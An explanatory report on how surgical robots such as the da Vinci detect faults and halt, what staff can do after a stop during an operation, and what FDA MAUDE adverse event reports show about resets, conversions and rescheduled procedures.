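# Automated interlocks that stop surgery: evidence from medical device reports

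## What is an interlock, and why can stopping an operation harm the patient?

An interlock is a mechanism that automatically blocks or halts a machine's action when a required condition no longer holds. A microwave oven has one in its door. Surgical robots have many. Their computers check sensors, motors and data links throughout an operation and halt the arms when a check fails. This protects the patient from an arm that might move wrongly, but it also interrupts the surgery and leaves the surgeon without the tool they were using. How much that matters depends on when it happens.

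Gallbladder removal is a common abdominal operation. The patient is under general anaesthesia. The surgeon makes a few small cuts, inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room, and passes a camera and long thin instruments through tubes in the cuts. If the team is using a robot, they attach its arms to those tubes, which surgeons call docking. One instrument lifts the gallbladder while others free the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which brings blood. The surgeon closes each with clips, cuts between the clips, peels the gallbladder off the liver with an instrument that cuts with electric current, and takes it out in a bag.

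If the robot stops before the first incision, the patient has no wound. Staff can restart the machine, the surgeon can operate by hand with ordinary keyhole instruments, or the anaesthetist can wake the patient and the hospital can reschedule the operation. The patient may have had an anaesthetic without the operation, which is a real but limited harm.

If the system stops during dissection, the instruments are still inside the body. One grasper is probably holding the gallbladder up, and its jaws may stay closed on tissue until someone releases them. If nothing is bleeding, the team has time to read the error message and try a restart. But if a small vessel on the liver is oozing, the surgeon can't use the instrument that would have sealed it, and blood slowly covers the view the team needs to fix the problem.

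A stop is worse when an artery is only partly clipped. Suppose the clip applier halts with its jaws half closed on a nicked artery. The artery keeps bleeding after the robot stops. The half-closed clip can slip, and pulling the instrument away can tear the vessel. The patient would have been safer if the robot had kept moving for two more seconds to close the clip. Now someone at the operating table has to press on the vessel with another instrument or open the abdomen.

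Most of the danger has passed by closure. The clips are holding, the gallbladder is out, and the surgeon sews up the cuts by hand, often after the team has wheeled the robot away. A stop at this stage does little harm unless the patient bleeds late and the team wants to use the robot again.

### The robot and the people around it

The robot in this example is teleoperated, meaning that it reproduces hand movements a surgeon makes at a console. The best-known robot of this kind is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. *Surgical and Interventional Robotics* (Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues, 2008) describes its design. The surgeon sits at the console, grasps two handles and looks at a stereo display. Foot pedals change the mode, for example which arms the handles drive. At the patient's side, three or four robotic arms carry the camera and instruments such as scissors,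 graspers and needle holders. The designers aligned the display and handles so that the instruments inside the patient seem to be where the surgeon's hands are. The da Vinci of that time gave no force feedback, so surgeons judged force by eye, from the tautness of a suture or the way tissue bent.

The surgeon's console stands apart from the operating table, where an assistant, who is often a second surgeon, works with a nurse who handles the sterile instruments. The anaesthetist manages the patient's breathing and circulation. *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?* (Clanahan and Awad, 2023) describes the surgeon as isolated, because the usual exchange of looks and words with the team is gone. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) is an account of the first international safety standard for surgical robots by the leader of the group that drafted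 it. It notes that a surgeon concentrating on the camera view cannot watch the arms outside the body, so other staff have to.

When the robot stops, the person who knows most about the state of the operation is away from the table, and the people who can reach the patient are working around the robot's arms. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026), gives both as reasons why life-saving help can come late. To get full access, the team must first undock the robot, which means removing its instruments and arms from the patient. The handover, or transfer of control from the machine to a person, includes the time needed to undock.

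### Why standing still is usually safe in a factory

Much of engineers' thinking about interlocks comes from machines that work on metal and plastic. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2025), a British edition of an international standard, covers devices that prevent the dangerous parts of a machine from operating under specified conditions, usually when a guard is open. Engineers applied the same approach to factory robots, and Chinzei traces it to a 1992 standard that strictly required robots and people to be kept apart. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, calls for every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop, both of which must halt all robot motion and other hazardous functions.

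This reasoning is sound for a welding robot because nearly all the danger comes from the machine's own energy. Cutting that energy removes most of the danger, and the half-welded car door can be finished later.

The first part of that arrangement is impossible in surgery, because nobody can fence the patient off. Kazanzides and colleagues point out that patient and staff have to be inside the robot's workspace, that the robot may hold a cutting tool meant to touch the patient, and that a patient under anaesthesia cannot move out of the way. Chinzei adds that an event that would be harmless outside the body can be fatal inside it. These dangers make interlocks more necessary. For instance, if the sensor that measures a joint's position fails, the controller may keep driving the motor to correct an error that never shrinks, and the arm moves until it hits something. An interlock that cuts the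 motor's power is plainly better than letting the arm keep moving.

Some of the danger in surgery comes from the patient's condition and continues after the machine stops. The wound keeps bleeding, and the patient still needs a ventilator to breathe and keeps absorbing anaesthetic for as long as the operation lasts. A machine stop therefore removes the risk from wrong motion but prolongs the risk from unfinished surgery. Whether the patient benefits depends on how dangerous further motion would have been and how soon somebody can finish the work by other means. A false stop, which is a machine stop when continuing would have been safe, prolongs the risk from unfinished surgery without any benefit to the patient.

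The problem can arise hours into major surgery. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) includes a 2012 report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, of repeated system errors that left a surgeon unable to control the robot's arms about three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas. Without a sense of touch, staff can also find it hard to remove a malfunctioning instrument from the body safely, according to the same paper.

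### Different events that share a vocabulary

The literature on robotic surgery often merges events that have different consequences for the patient. These are the meanings that keep them apart:

- A *machine stop* means that the device ceases motion or energy delivery, whatever then happens to the operation.
- A *recoverable fault* is one that staff can clear so that robotic work resumes. A *non-recoverable fault* ends robotic work for that operation.
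- A *conversion* means that the surgeon finishes the operation by another method, either open surgery or manual keyhole surgery.
- An *abandoned procedure* is an operation that the team ends or postpones before completion. Many reports call it "aborted".

Any of these can occur without the others. Staff may clear a stop in a minute and carry on with the robot. A surgeon may convert because of dense scar tissue while the robot is working properly. Motion can also stop while energy does not. On the three-armed research platform in *ARTS* (2026), the stop button makes the arms hold their pose, but staff must use the generator's own power switch to shut off the cutting current.

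Published categories match these distinctions only loosely. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) sorts reports to the FDA by whether the team reset the system, converted or rescheduled, and one report can fall under several of these headings. The rescheduled group includes both operations that teams abandoned partway and operations they postponed before starting, which are very different for the patient. The paper also cautions that a conversion is not in itself an adverse event. *Safety For Surgical Robotics* (Hourtash, 2009), a talk by an Intuitive Surgical engineer, gives "Injuries, Converts, & Aborts" as the measurements of safety-related failure. These would not include a stop that staff quickly cleared and that hurt nobody.

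The meaning of "non-recoverable" varies even more. According to the *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)*, a light on the robot's arm glows yellow for a recoverable fault and red for a non-recoverable one, but a restart clears some of the red faults and the operation continues. Büdeyri and colleagues apply the same terms to surgical emergencies in general, counting minor bleeding as recoverable and cardiac arrest as non-recoverable. A total of "non-recoverable errors" across papers may therefore combine robot faults with cardiac arrests.

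Even the term "interlock" is used loosely. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), which describes a research robot for removing part of a kidney, includes among its safety interlocks an assistant who can unplug the cutting tool. This manual stop is useful, but only as fast as the assistant. The robot also has interlocks in the strict sense. When the supervisor shuts down the program that sends commands, a watchdog (a timer that checks for fresh commands) begins a controlled stop of the arm within two or eight milliseconds, depending on the arm.

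The term *safe state* needs the most careful definition. In Hourtash's talk, it describes only the robot. A relay grounds the power supply, the motors lose power and the brakes stop the arms. The robot in the gallbladder example could meet all of these conditions while the artery bled. To protect the patient, a safe state has to be defined for the machine and patient together, as a condition in which the risk is acceptable until someone acts. The standard that Chinzei describes also refers to unacceptable risk, though what it legally requires of a stop is a separate question.

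Braking to a halt is one possible *fallback*, the predefined behaviour a machine switches to when it can no longer continue normally. *State of the Art and Future Opportunities in MRI-Guided Robot-Assisted Surgery* describes two common responses to a failed check, freezing the robot or letting it go limp, and a mixed one in which the arm locks but a person can still draw the instrument out. The choice depends heavily on the application.

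### What MAUDE is and who files the reports

The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* is a large public record of these events. It holds reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn of a death or serious injury in which one of their devices may have played a part. They must also report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Importers have similar duties but send malfunction reports to the manufacturer. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but need not report malfunctions. Doctors, nurses and patients may report voluntarily. A stop that injures nobody will therefore usually enter the database only if the manufacturer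 hears of it and thinks a repeat could do serious harm. Each report has fixed fields, such as the device and the type of event, a short written account and any comments from the manufacturer. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that manufacturers and distributors had filed nearly all the reports on surgical robots, and they treat MAUDE counts as lower bounds because many events go unreported. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a single system for all the products it regulates would replace MAUDE that May.

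### From teleoperation to autonomy

Surgical robots differ in how much of the operation they do themselves. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-level scale and puts the da Vinci at level 1 because the surgeon controls it entirely. It puts the TSolution One, which is used for hip and knee replacement, at level 3. The TSolution One's software makes a plan based on the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues found no robots at level 4 or 5 among those the FDA had cleared by December 2023.

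Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 of a different scale. They describe radiosurgery, which aims a planned dose of radiation at a target in the brain, as following the same pattern. They reason that the machine, not the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue, even though the machine follows a fixed program. Because a system's level depends on the scale used, plain descriptions are more reliable. In teleoperation, the surgeon makes every movement. In automatic execution, the machine carries out a plan that a surgeon has approved. A highly autonomous system chooses and carries out surgical steps itself while a person supervises. The kidney robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* falls between the last two because it makes its own plans, but its cutting arm cannot move until the supervisor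 has approved each one.

According to an international technical report that Chinzei summarises, more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk, but it can create new hazardous situations, such as an operator losing track of what is going on. When a teleoperated robot stops, the surgeon knows what the last movement was and what the next one was going to be. The supervisor of a highly autonomous system may have to work out both before taking over, so the handover could be slower. But a machine that plans its own steps could, in principle, finish closing a clip before it stops. The da Vinci that Chinzei describes cannot do this once it has cut the surgeon off, because it generates no movements of its own.

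## How does a surgical robot detect a fault and stop?

A control program moves a da Vinci arm by repeatedly reading the position of each joint, comparing it with the position the surgeon's hand movement calls for, and sending current to the motor. Each pass through this loop is called a servo cycle. Hourtash sorts faults by how quickly they develop. The automatic stop is for fast faults, such as a position sensor that stops counting, because the arm can go wrong within a cycle, before anyone could react. Slower faults, such as calibration drift in the program that compensates for the arm's weight, take several seconds or longer to develop, and a person often has to judge what to do.

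The manufacturer's documents describe what happens next. A draft manual for the da Vinci Si (Intuitive Surgical, 2014) covers what staff will see and should do. *Fault Reaction, Fault Isolation, and Graceful Degradation in a Robotic System* (Burns, Fuelling and colleagues, 2015), a patent application by Intuitive, describes electronics that would produce this behaviour. A patent application sets out a design, so it doesn't prove that any robot on sale works exactly that way. Models newer than the Si may also differ in detail.

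### From a bad reading to a braked arm

Each sensor reading must pass a series of checks before it can affect a motor. In Hourtash's list, the software first checks whether the reading is within possible limits, whether the sensor is working properly and whether the message arrived intact. It then compares the reading with a second sensor on the same joint and with a mathematical model of a properly working arm. If they all agree, the software calculates the motor command and checks it against a duplicate calculation, a set of limits and a model. The software also stores "true" as the pattern 10100101 instead of a single 1, so that one corrupted bit cannot change "false" to "true".

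The robot detects communication failures in a similar way. In the patent design, messages travel along a chain of small controllers inside the arm, each running one or more motors and their brakes. A checksum, a number calculated from the message and sent with it, reveals whether the message was corrupted, and a watchdog timer detects messages that never arrive.

Intuitive Surgical's *Faults on the da Vinci Xi Surgical System Patient Cart Arms* (2015) reports that some robots were stopping with error 23008, which meant that the two position sensors on a joint gave different readings. The company traced the problem to one manufactured lot of secondary sensors, which check the primary ones. If the primary sensors were right, these were false stops in hindsight. But stopping was reasonable, because software has no simple way to tell which of two conflicting readings is wrong. A third sensor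 would allow a majority vote. Burns and colleagues mention triple redundancy as a way to keep working through a failure, and note that it adds cost.

When a check fails in the patent design, the controller that found the fault cuts power to its motors, applies its brakes, or does both. It also raises the voltage on a wire shared by all the controllers in that arm, and the other controllers then stop their own motors without waiting for a diagnosis. Hourtash also describes a circuit that shorts the unpowered motors, so any remaining movement generates a current that resists it.

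The robot stops before it diagnoses the fault. The controller sends a central processor an error message identifying what failed, where, and how serious the fault is. The processor freezes the commands to every arm, then works out whether the fault affects only one arm or could make the others unsafe. If it affects only one, the others can return to work once the user has chosen how to proceed. Otherwise, all the arms go into the braked condition. Even a minor fault in one arm therefore briefly interrupts the whole operation. This is consistent with the Si manual, which states that any fault locks all the arms.

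Burns and colleagues call the braked condition a "safe state". As in Hourtash's talk, the term describes only the robot. In a later patent for a robot with a flexible instrument, *Systems and methods for fault reaction mechanisms for medical robotic systems*, the reaction depends on the class of fault and on what the system was doing at the time.

### What staff can do next

After a fault, the Si beeps, displays a message and lights a lamp on the affected arm, or on every arm if the fault is not confined to one. The surgeon can no longer move anything from the console. The assistant can still hold down a button to free an arm and move it by hand, although the arm is stiffer than usual.

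If the software treats a fault as recoverable, staff can press a button marked Recover. Control returns after two seconds, but the robot faults again at once if the cause is still present. Intuitive Surgical warns that overriding a fault without understanding its cause may let the arms move uncontrolled by up to 2 cm and the surgeon's handles by up to 5 cm. A 2 cm movement could tear the cystic artery if an instrument is beside it. The manual therefore asks staff to understand the cause thoroughly before overriding the fault, but they may not have time if the patient is bleeding.

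For a fault in one arm, staff can instead disable that arm and carry on with the others, but they cannot enable it again until the robot restarts. In the gallbladder operation, this might work well if the failed arm were idle. If it were holding up the gallbladder, the assistant would first have to free its jaws by hand and find another way to hold the organ. If one of the surgeon's two handles is disabled, the surgeon cannot move the camera from that console.

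The table combines the fault classes in the patent application with the steps in the manual.

| Fault, as the software classes it | What staff can do | What the surgeon can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable, one arm | Press Recover or disable the arm | Use every arm if recovery works, otherwise the remaining arms |
| Non-recoverable, one arm | Disable the arm | Use the remaining arms |
| Recoverable, whole system | Press Recover | Use every arm if the cause has gone |
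| Non-recoverable, whole system | Remove the instruments and restart | Nothing robotic during the restart; then everything if it clears the fault, or conversion if it does not |

These classes describe the options the software offers, which can differ from what happens to the operation. Burns and colleagues define "recoverable" to mean only that the user may attempt a recovery. *Intuitive—da Vinci X and Xi Surgical Systems* (2018), an alert from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes a manufacturing variation that could cause a "recoverable" fault to persist and leave an arm inoperable. A restart also clears some "non-recoverable" faults, so counting on-screen labels would give the wrong number of operations that lost the use of the robot. This affects how to interpret the FDA reports, 5% of which involved system errors according to Alemzadeh and colleagues.

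Some faults end robotic work, including some outside the robot's arms. ECRI's *Intuitive—da Vinci Si and Xi Surgical System Surgeon Side Consoles* (2017) describes a circuit board whose failure could produce a non-recoverable error or stop the console from powering on. Intuitive had received no reports of injuries from it. An FDA recall entry covers a damaged connector in the mechanism that adjusts the surgeon's viewer, headrest, armrest and pedals. Staff can disable the adjustment and leave these parts in place, but the entry still lists a delayed or abandoned procedure as a possible result.

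### Restarting with a patient on the table

To restart an Si during surgery, the team takes every instrument out of the patient, though the camera can stay. Someone presses the power button, waits several seconds for the machine to shut down, and presses the button again. The team puts the instruments back once the robot has started. During the restart, the console and touchscreen show no picture. If an artery were bleeding, the team would need a separate keyhole camera to keep watching it, or would have to open the abdomen.

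Removing the instruments may be dangerous if one of them is holding a vessel shut. Intuitive Surgical therefore tells staff to leave such an instrument in place and watch its arm closely for movement during the restart, a precaution that relies on staff rather than an interlock.

If the robot is restarted more than ten minutes after shutdown, the software treats the restart as a new operation and deducts another use from each instrument. Most da Vinci instruments have a fixed number of uses, and one with none left will not engage for a new operation. Together, these rules imply that a long interruption could lock out an instrument that was working when the robot stopped, although the manual does not mention this.

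### Freeing jaws that are closed on tissue

Pressing the emergency stop on the Si brakes the arms and leaves the instruments in their last commanded position. Closed jaws stay closed, though their grip may weaken. This prevents a grasper from dropping an organ or releasing a vessel, but it also leaves the patient attached to a machine that the surgeon cannot control.

If the console still works, Intuitive Surgical recommends using it to open the jaws. Otherwise the assistant does it with a small sterile tool, as follows:

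1. Press the emergency stop, if the robot has not already faulted, so that the arm cannot move during the release.
2. Insert the tool into a socket on the instrument's housing, outside the patient.
3. Watch the surgical site and turn the tool about a quarter turn, anticlockwise for most instruments but clockwise for Harmonic instruments and 8 mm clip appliers.
4. Clear the tissue from the jaws, moving the arm by hand if necessary.
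5. Take out the tool, squeeze the levers on the housing and withdraw the instrument.

Turning the tool too far or in the wrong direction can move the instrument unexpectedly or damage the mechanism. The exception for clip appliers is easy to get wrong in an emergency, and a clip applier is likely to be on a vessel. The team also has to see the jaws, which is difficult if the fault has cut off the camera image. Staff must not use the instrument again after the release.

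According to Intuitive's catalogue, staplers for the newer X and Xi have their own release kit, which also opens the jaws with about a quarter turn. Intuitive has changed the older equipment at least once. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1964-2014*, a copy of an FDA entry, records that the company updated the manuals and release kits and withdrew an emergency grip-release wrench.

Once the jaws are free, the team can undock the robot and convert. The buttons that free the arms still work during a fault. If the robot has lost all power, staff can push the arms out of the way against the brakes. Büdeyri and colleagues describe a hospital protocol in which one agreed phrase starts the emergency undocking and each person has a set task. In drills with a mannequin, the time fell with practice from 3 minutes to 40 seconds. Undocking could take longer with a real patient and an instrument clamped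 on tissue.

### When the power fails

The da Vinci has a surgeon's console, a cart that carries the arms, and a vision cart that processes the picture. All three need power for the robot to function, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-3254-2018*, a copy of an FDA entry. The recall concerned redundant power supplies for the console and the arm cart of the Si, X and Xi. Intuitive had received or built some units incorrectly, and they could fail before or during use. A backup gives less protection if it has the same defect as the main unit.

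If someone unplugs the arm cart of an Si, the robot stops with a recoverable fault. Staff can clear the fault and use basic functions on battery power. Intuitive Surgical states that the battery is meant to let the team remove the equipment from the patient safely, not to continue the operation. The team would then finish the surgery another way. An emergency power-off button on the back of the cart cuts all power to the cart, and the robot then needs a full restart. The emergency stop at the console is much easier to undo.

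*Citizen Petition* (2026) asks the FDA for a Class I recall, the most serious kind, of the newer da Vinci 5. It alleges that, because of a defect, a power failure during surgery causes a long reboot, loss of vision and control, and possibly loss of the gas that holds the abdomen open. Intuitive denies that there is a defect. Its *Clarification Regarding December 2024 Customer Communication* (2026) says that a limited number of hospitals had repeated interruptions at the wall outlet, that the company wrote to customers to repeat existing advice, and that the robot works as intended on a stable power supply. Intuitive later changed the software and reports no related complaints in more than 36,000 procedures since the latest update.

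The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a device fault. An outage may well begin in the hospital's wiring, but the patient's risk depends on how long the robot takes to start working again and whether the camera and gas keep working until then. Intuitive's statement gives no figures for either. The absence of complaints is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many of those 36,000 procedures had a power interruption.

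In May 2026, Synaptic Digest's *J&J Power Failures, FDA Data Rules, and Top QMSR Hot Spots* (2026), a newsletter for device engineers, reported a Johnson & Johnson safety notice about "unexpected power shutdowns" in one of its surgical robots. The newsletter did not name the robot or establish a cause, so the notice cannot yet be compared with the da Vinci cases. It did explain how backup power works in general. When the wall supply drops, capacitors keep the electronics running for a short time. If switching to the battery takes longer than that, the computer reboots. Engineers can miss this problem if they test only by pulling the plug, because a slow drop in voltage may disrupt the switching circuit.

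### Interlocks on single functions

Other interlocks block one function while the rest of the robot keeps working. Surgeons encounter these more often than system faults, and most are easy to clear.

Infrared sensors in the Si's viewer detect whether the surgeon's head is in place. If it is not, the arms do not follow the handles. This protects against a knocked handle moving an instrument while the surgeon is talking to the assistant. The instruments stay where they are, so a grasper keeps its hold, but the surgeon cannot use them to control bleeding until returning to the viewer. The sensors do not detect whether the surgeon is paying attention, and they offer no protection if the surgeon lets go of the handles while still looking into the viewer. Intuitive Surgical warns that the handles may then move uncontrollably and seriously harm the patient.

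Before taking control of an instrument, the surgeon has to move the handle slightly and match its opening angle to that of the instrument's jaws. Otherwise, jaws holding tissue could spring open as control returned. Clip appliers have a stricter rule, and must be more than 90% open before the robot will let them close. Taken literally, this rule could stop the surgeon from finishing the squeeze on the clip half closed on an artery, even after a successful recovery, because the jaws would first have to open and let go of the vessel.

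**Instrument recognition.** The Si identifies each instrument when the assistant attaches it, and beeps three times when the instrument engages. An instrument type that is new to the robot may need up to 15 seconds to load its settings. The surgeon cannot control an instrument that the robot does not recognise, that has expired, or whose tip is still inside the tube. These checks protect against driving an instrument with the wrong settings, using a worn one, or moving one out of sight. When a check fails, the surgeon must wait while the assistant reseats or replaces the instrument. An interlock can also fail to block what it should. ItsRecalled's *Intuitive Surgical, Inc. recalls Brand Name*, a copy of an FDA report, attributes a November 2025 recall of the X, Xi and da Vinci 5 to a software error in the handling of instrument arms that failed an important check.

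A surgical stapler closes tissue between its jaws and then drives in rows of staples. On the da Vinci Si, one pedal clamps and another fires, so the surgeon can check the position before firing, which is hard to reverse. If the surgeon stops after clamping, the tissue is still in the jaws and unsealed. Separate pedals also do not ensure that the staples will hold. Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive recalls surgical stapler reloads following patient death* reports four serious injuries and one death linked to da Vinci staple cartridges that failed to close blood vessels properly.

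**Electrical energy.** The Si lets only one energy instrument fire at a time. If the surgeon presses a second pedal, the first instrument stops, and neither will fire until the surgeon releases both pedals. Attaching two instruments of the same energy type disables that type until staff remove one. Pressing the camera pedal also cuts off energy. These rules reduce the chance of burning tissue with the wrong instrument or one that is out of view, but they can stop an instrument partway through sealing a vessel. On the single-port da Vinci SP, the generator also interrupts energy when it detects a short circuit between an instrument's two electrodes. Intuitive's manual describes messages and tones that alert the surgeon and the staff at the table. The cut-offs have not prevented every unwanted activation. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-0133-2023* concerns X and Xi robots that could deliver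 energy inadvertently when certain combinations of bipolar instruments were attached.

Some failures trigger no interlock. According to ItsRecalled's *Intuitive Surgical, Inc. recalls da Vinci 5 Surgeon Console Viewer Display*, outdated firmware could black out one or both displays in the surgeon's viewer without the robot detecting a fault. A surgeon who loses both displays will know at once to stop moving, but the loss of one is harder to notice because the picture remains, without the sense of depth.

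## What do FDA adverse event reports show about stopped operations?

The most detailed published count of stopped robotic operations in MAUDE, by Alemzadeh and colleagues, covers 2000 to 2013. It ends before the da Vinci Xi went on sale, but *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls it the most comprehensive data on adverse events.

Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports about surgical robots and their instruments. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, so there were roughly six reports per thousand operations. Reporters labelled 8,061 of the events as malfunctions, 1,391 as injuries and 144 as deaths. The other 1,028 had the label "Other" or no label. Most of the reports have little to do with a machine stop. The researchers found mention of a reset, a conversion or a rescheduled operation in only 1,104, about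 a tenth of the total.

### How the researchers found the stops

The fixed fields in a MAUDE report do not show how the team finished the operation. That information, if reported, is in the short written account, so Alemzadeh and colleagues wrote a program to analyse the accounts. The program searched 2.9 million records for the names of robots and their makers, and removed duplicates created when one event produced a record for each device involved. It then looked for words from prepared lists of injuries, operations, instruments and malfunctions. It used grammatical rules to interpret the sentences and detect negation, so that a statement that the surgeon did *not* convert would not count as a conversion.

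People reviewed the output of each step, and experts checked the terms "converted" and "rescheduled" by hand. The program also found 160 reports that described an injury but that the reporter had filed under another label.

These checks cannot recover details that the reporter left out. Almost half the reports did not name the type of surgery, and 3,067 did not fit any of the program's specific malfunction categories. Many reports probably also omitted when the fault appeared. Of the 246 operations rescheduled after a malfunction, the researchers identified only 20 that were rescheduled because of a fault found before the start. That looks low, because in one hospital's series, six of nine serious malfunctions were discovered before the patient was anaesthetised.

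### What teams did after a system error

The table gives the main results. One event can appear in several rows, and a team may have taken more than one action.

| Problem | Reports | Labelled "Other" | Resets | Conversions | Rescheduled | Labelled injury | Labelled death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 468 | 231 | 330 | 133 | 23 | 1 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 236 | 53 | 145 | 94 | 18 | 0 |
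| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 41 | 3 | 38 | 5 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended instrument operation | 1,078 | 105 | 31 | 93 | 21 | 52 | 2 |
| Remaining malfunctions | 5,092 | 74 | 20 | 62 | 13 | 55 | 1 |
| All reports, with or without a malfunction | 10,624 | 1,028 | 334 | 780 | 270 | 1,391 | 144 |

In this study, a system error is a problem that the robot detected and could not clear by itself, so this row is the closest count of interlocks halting the robot. Teams reset the robot in 43.1% of system errors, converted the operation in 61.6% and rescheduled it in 24.8%.

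System errors and imaging problems together appear in only 7.4% of the reports, but those reports include 59.2% of all conversions and 81.8% of all reschedulings. Grouping the two makes sense because a surgeon who loses the picture has to stop, even if no interlock has triggered. Broken instruments are far more common but easier to work around, since changing an instrument takes between 30 seconds and two minutes, according to Alemzadeh and colleagues.

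Harmless stops often go unreported, so the true proportion of system errors that lead to conversion is probably much lower than 62%.

A count of "malfunctions" taken straight from MAUDE could include nearly every broken instrument but leave out most of the stops. Reporters filed 468 of the 536 system errors (87%) as "Other" and only 44 as malfunctions, so even a search for malfunctions, injuries and deaths together would miss those 468. By contrast, they labelled 90% of the events with falling pieces as malfunctions. The paper does not explain the difference.

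### Which faults stopped the robot

Alemzadeh and colleagues list the most frequent error codes in an appendix to the preprint of the same study. About half of the events on the list (213 of 419) involved a disagreement between two position sensors on a joint, the same fault that caused error 23008 on the Xi. Others involved motor voltages that differed from what the processor expected, failed communication links, and power supplies outside their limits.

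The software classes the sensor disagreements as recoverable. Codes marked as non-recoverable in the list account for only 64 events, while 330 conversions followed system errors. The list does not show which codes led to conversion, and it omits the rarer ones. But unless the missing codes are very different, many teams must have converted after a fault classed as recoverable. This fits the narrow meaning of "recoverable" in Intuitive's patent application.

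Some of these conversions may have followed false stops. The error code is the same whichever sensor was wrong, so only inspecting the parts could show which conversions did.

### Why the injury counts do not measure what interlocks prevent

Reporters recorded an injury or death in 24 of the 536 system errors (4.5%) and in 54 of the 1,078 cases of unintended instrument operation (5.0%). A difference that small could easily be chance. Because interlocks are there largely to prevent wrong movements, the similar rates might be taken to mean that stopping is about as dangerous as moving wrongly, and that interlocks achieve very little.

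That does not follow, because to measure the benefit of an interlock we would have to know what would have happened to the same patients if the robot had kept going. Suppose a sensor fails and the brakes stop an arm just before it would have torn a vessel. If anyone reports the event, it goes into the database as a system error without an injury. The injury that the interlock prevented is not recorded anywhere.

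The row for unintended operation also combines instruments that moved without a command with instruments that would not work, were stuck open or closed, or were not recognised by the robot. An interlock is supposed to refuse an unrecognised instrument, so the comparison does not cleanly separate stopping from moving.

The two kinds of event probably also reach the FDA at different rates. An instrument that jumps is alarming and might prompt a report even when it touches nothing, whereas a brief stop is more of a nuisance. If harmless stops go unreported more often than harmless jumps, the 4.5% for stops is too high relative to the 5.0% for jumps. Correcting for this would require knowing how many of each went unreported.

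The comparison misses some of the harm from stopping as well as most of the benefit, because the label "injury" does not cover all of that harm. Teams converted after 330 of the 536 system errors, yet reporters labelled only 24 of the 536 as injuries or deaths. They evidently did not count most conversions as injuries, even though some of these patients will have woken with a long abdominal wound instead of a few small cuts. Time under anaesthetic while staff restart a robot would not usually count either.

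### Differences between specialties

Alemzadeh and colleagues also estimated rates by type of surgery for 2007 to 2013, comparing cardiothoracic (heart and chest) and head and neck surgery with gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Per 100,000 operations, the first group had 52.2 reported deaths compared with 5.7 in the second, 91.0 injuries compared with 71.5, and 89.7 conversions compared with 29.2. Rates of rescheduled operations differed less, at 16.1 and 10.8, and this difference could be due to chance because the first group had only 12 rescheduled operations.

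The researchers suggest that the operations in the first group are more complex and that surgeons had less experience of doing them with a robot. The pattern supports this. A faulty robot will fail its start-up test whatever operation is planned, so such faults should postpone surgery at similar rates across specialties, as they roughly did. Conversion rates, which also depend on bleeding, scar tissue and anatomy, differed more between specialties. Because these rates include conversions for any reason, they are a poor measure of how reliable the robot was in each specialty.

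The rates for the first group are also less certain. Intuitive did not publish the number of cardiothoracic and head and neck operations, so the researchers estimated it by subtracting the operations in other specialties from the total.

Among the common specialties, urology had unusually many rescheduled operations. It had 148, compared with 26 in gynaecology, despite having half as many reports. The paper gives no reason. Perhaps surgeons who normally remove the prostate with a robot would rather postpone than operate without it, while a hysterectomy is easier to finish with ordinary keyhole instruments.

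### How the picture changed as reporting changed

By contrast, the earliest national count, *Device failures associated with patient injuries during robot-assisted laparoscopic surgeries* (Andonian, Okeke and colleagues, 2008), found just 189 reports up to August 2007. Of these, 168 concerned the da Vinci and the rest the ZEUS, a rival robot that later left the market. More than half of the da Vinci events ended in open surgery. Including the few that were switched to manual keyhole surgery or rescheduled, 108 operations did not go ahead as planned. The researchers traced 104 of them to the instrument control system, a category that included system errors, emergency stops and blurred vision.

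The proportion of da Vinci reports that involved an open conversion fell from 94% in 2004 to 16% in the first eight months of 2007. Andonian and colleagues attribute the fall to growing experience. More reporting of minor faults probably contributed too, because reports without an open conversion rose from 1 to 30 over the same period. But the number of open conversions also fell, from 44 in 2006 to 6 in those eight months, and extra reports of minor faults cannot explain that. Late filing might explain part of that drop.

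A larger shift came in 2013, when the FDA received 4,124 malfunction reports and 938 injury reports, about half of the malfunction reports and about two-thirds of the injury reports for the whole 14 years. But when Alemzadeh and colleagues arranged events by the date of the operation, injuries and deaths had stayed fairly steady since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Many of the reports filed in 2013 must therefore have described earlier operations. The researchers point to a change in Intuitive's reporting practice in 2012, which mostly affected broken instrument cables, and to publicity after the FDA and the press raised safety concerns in early 2013.

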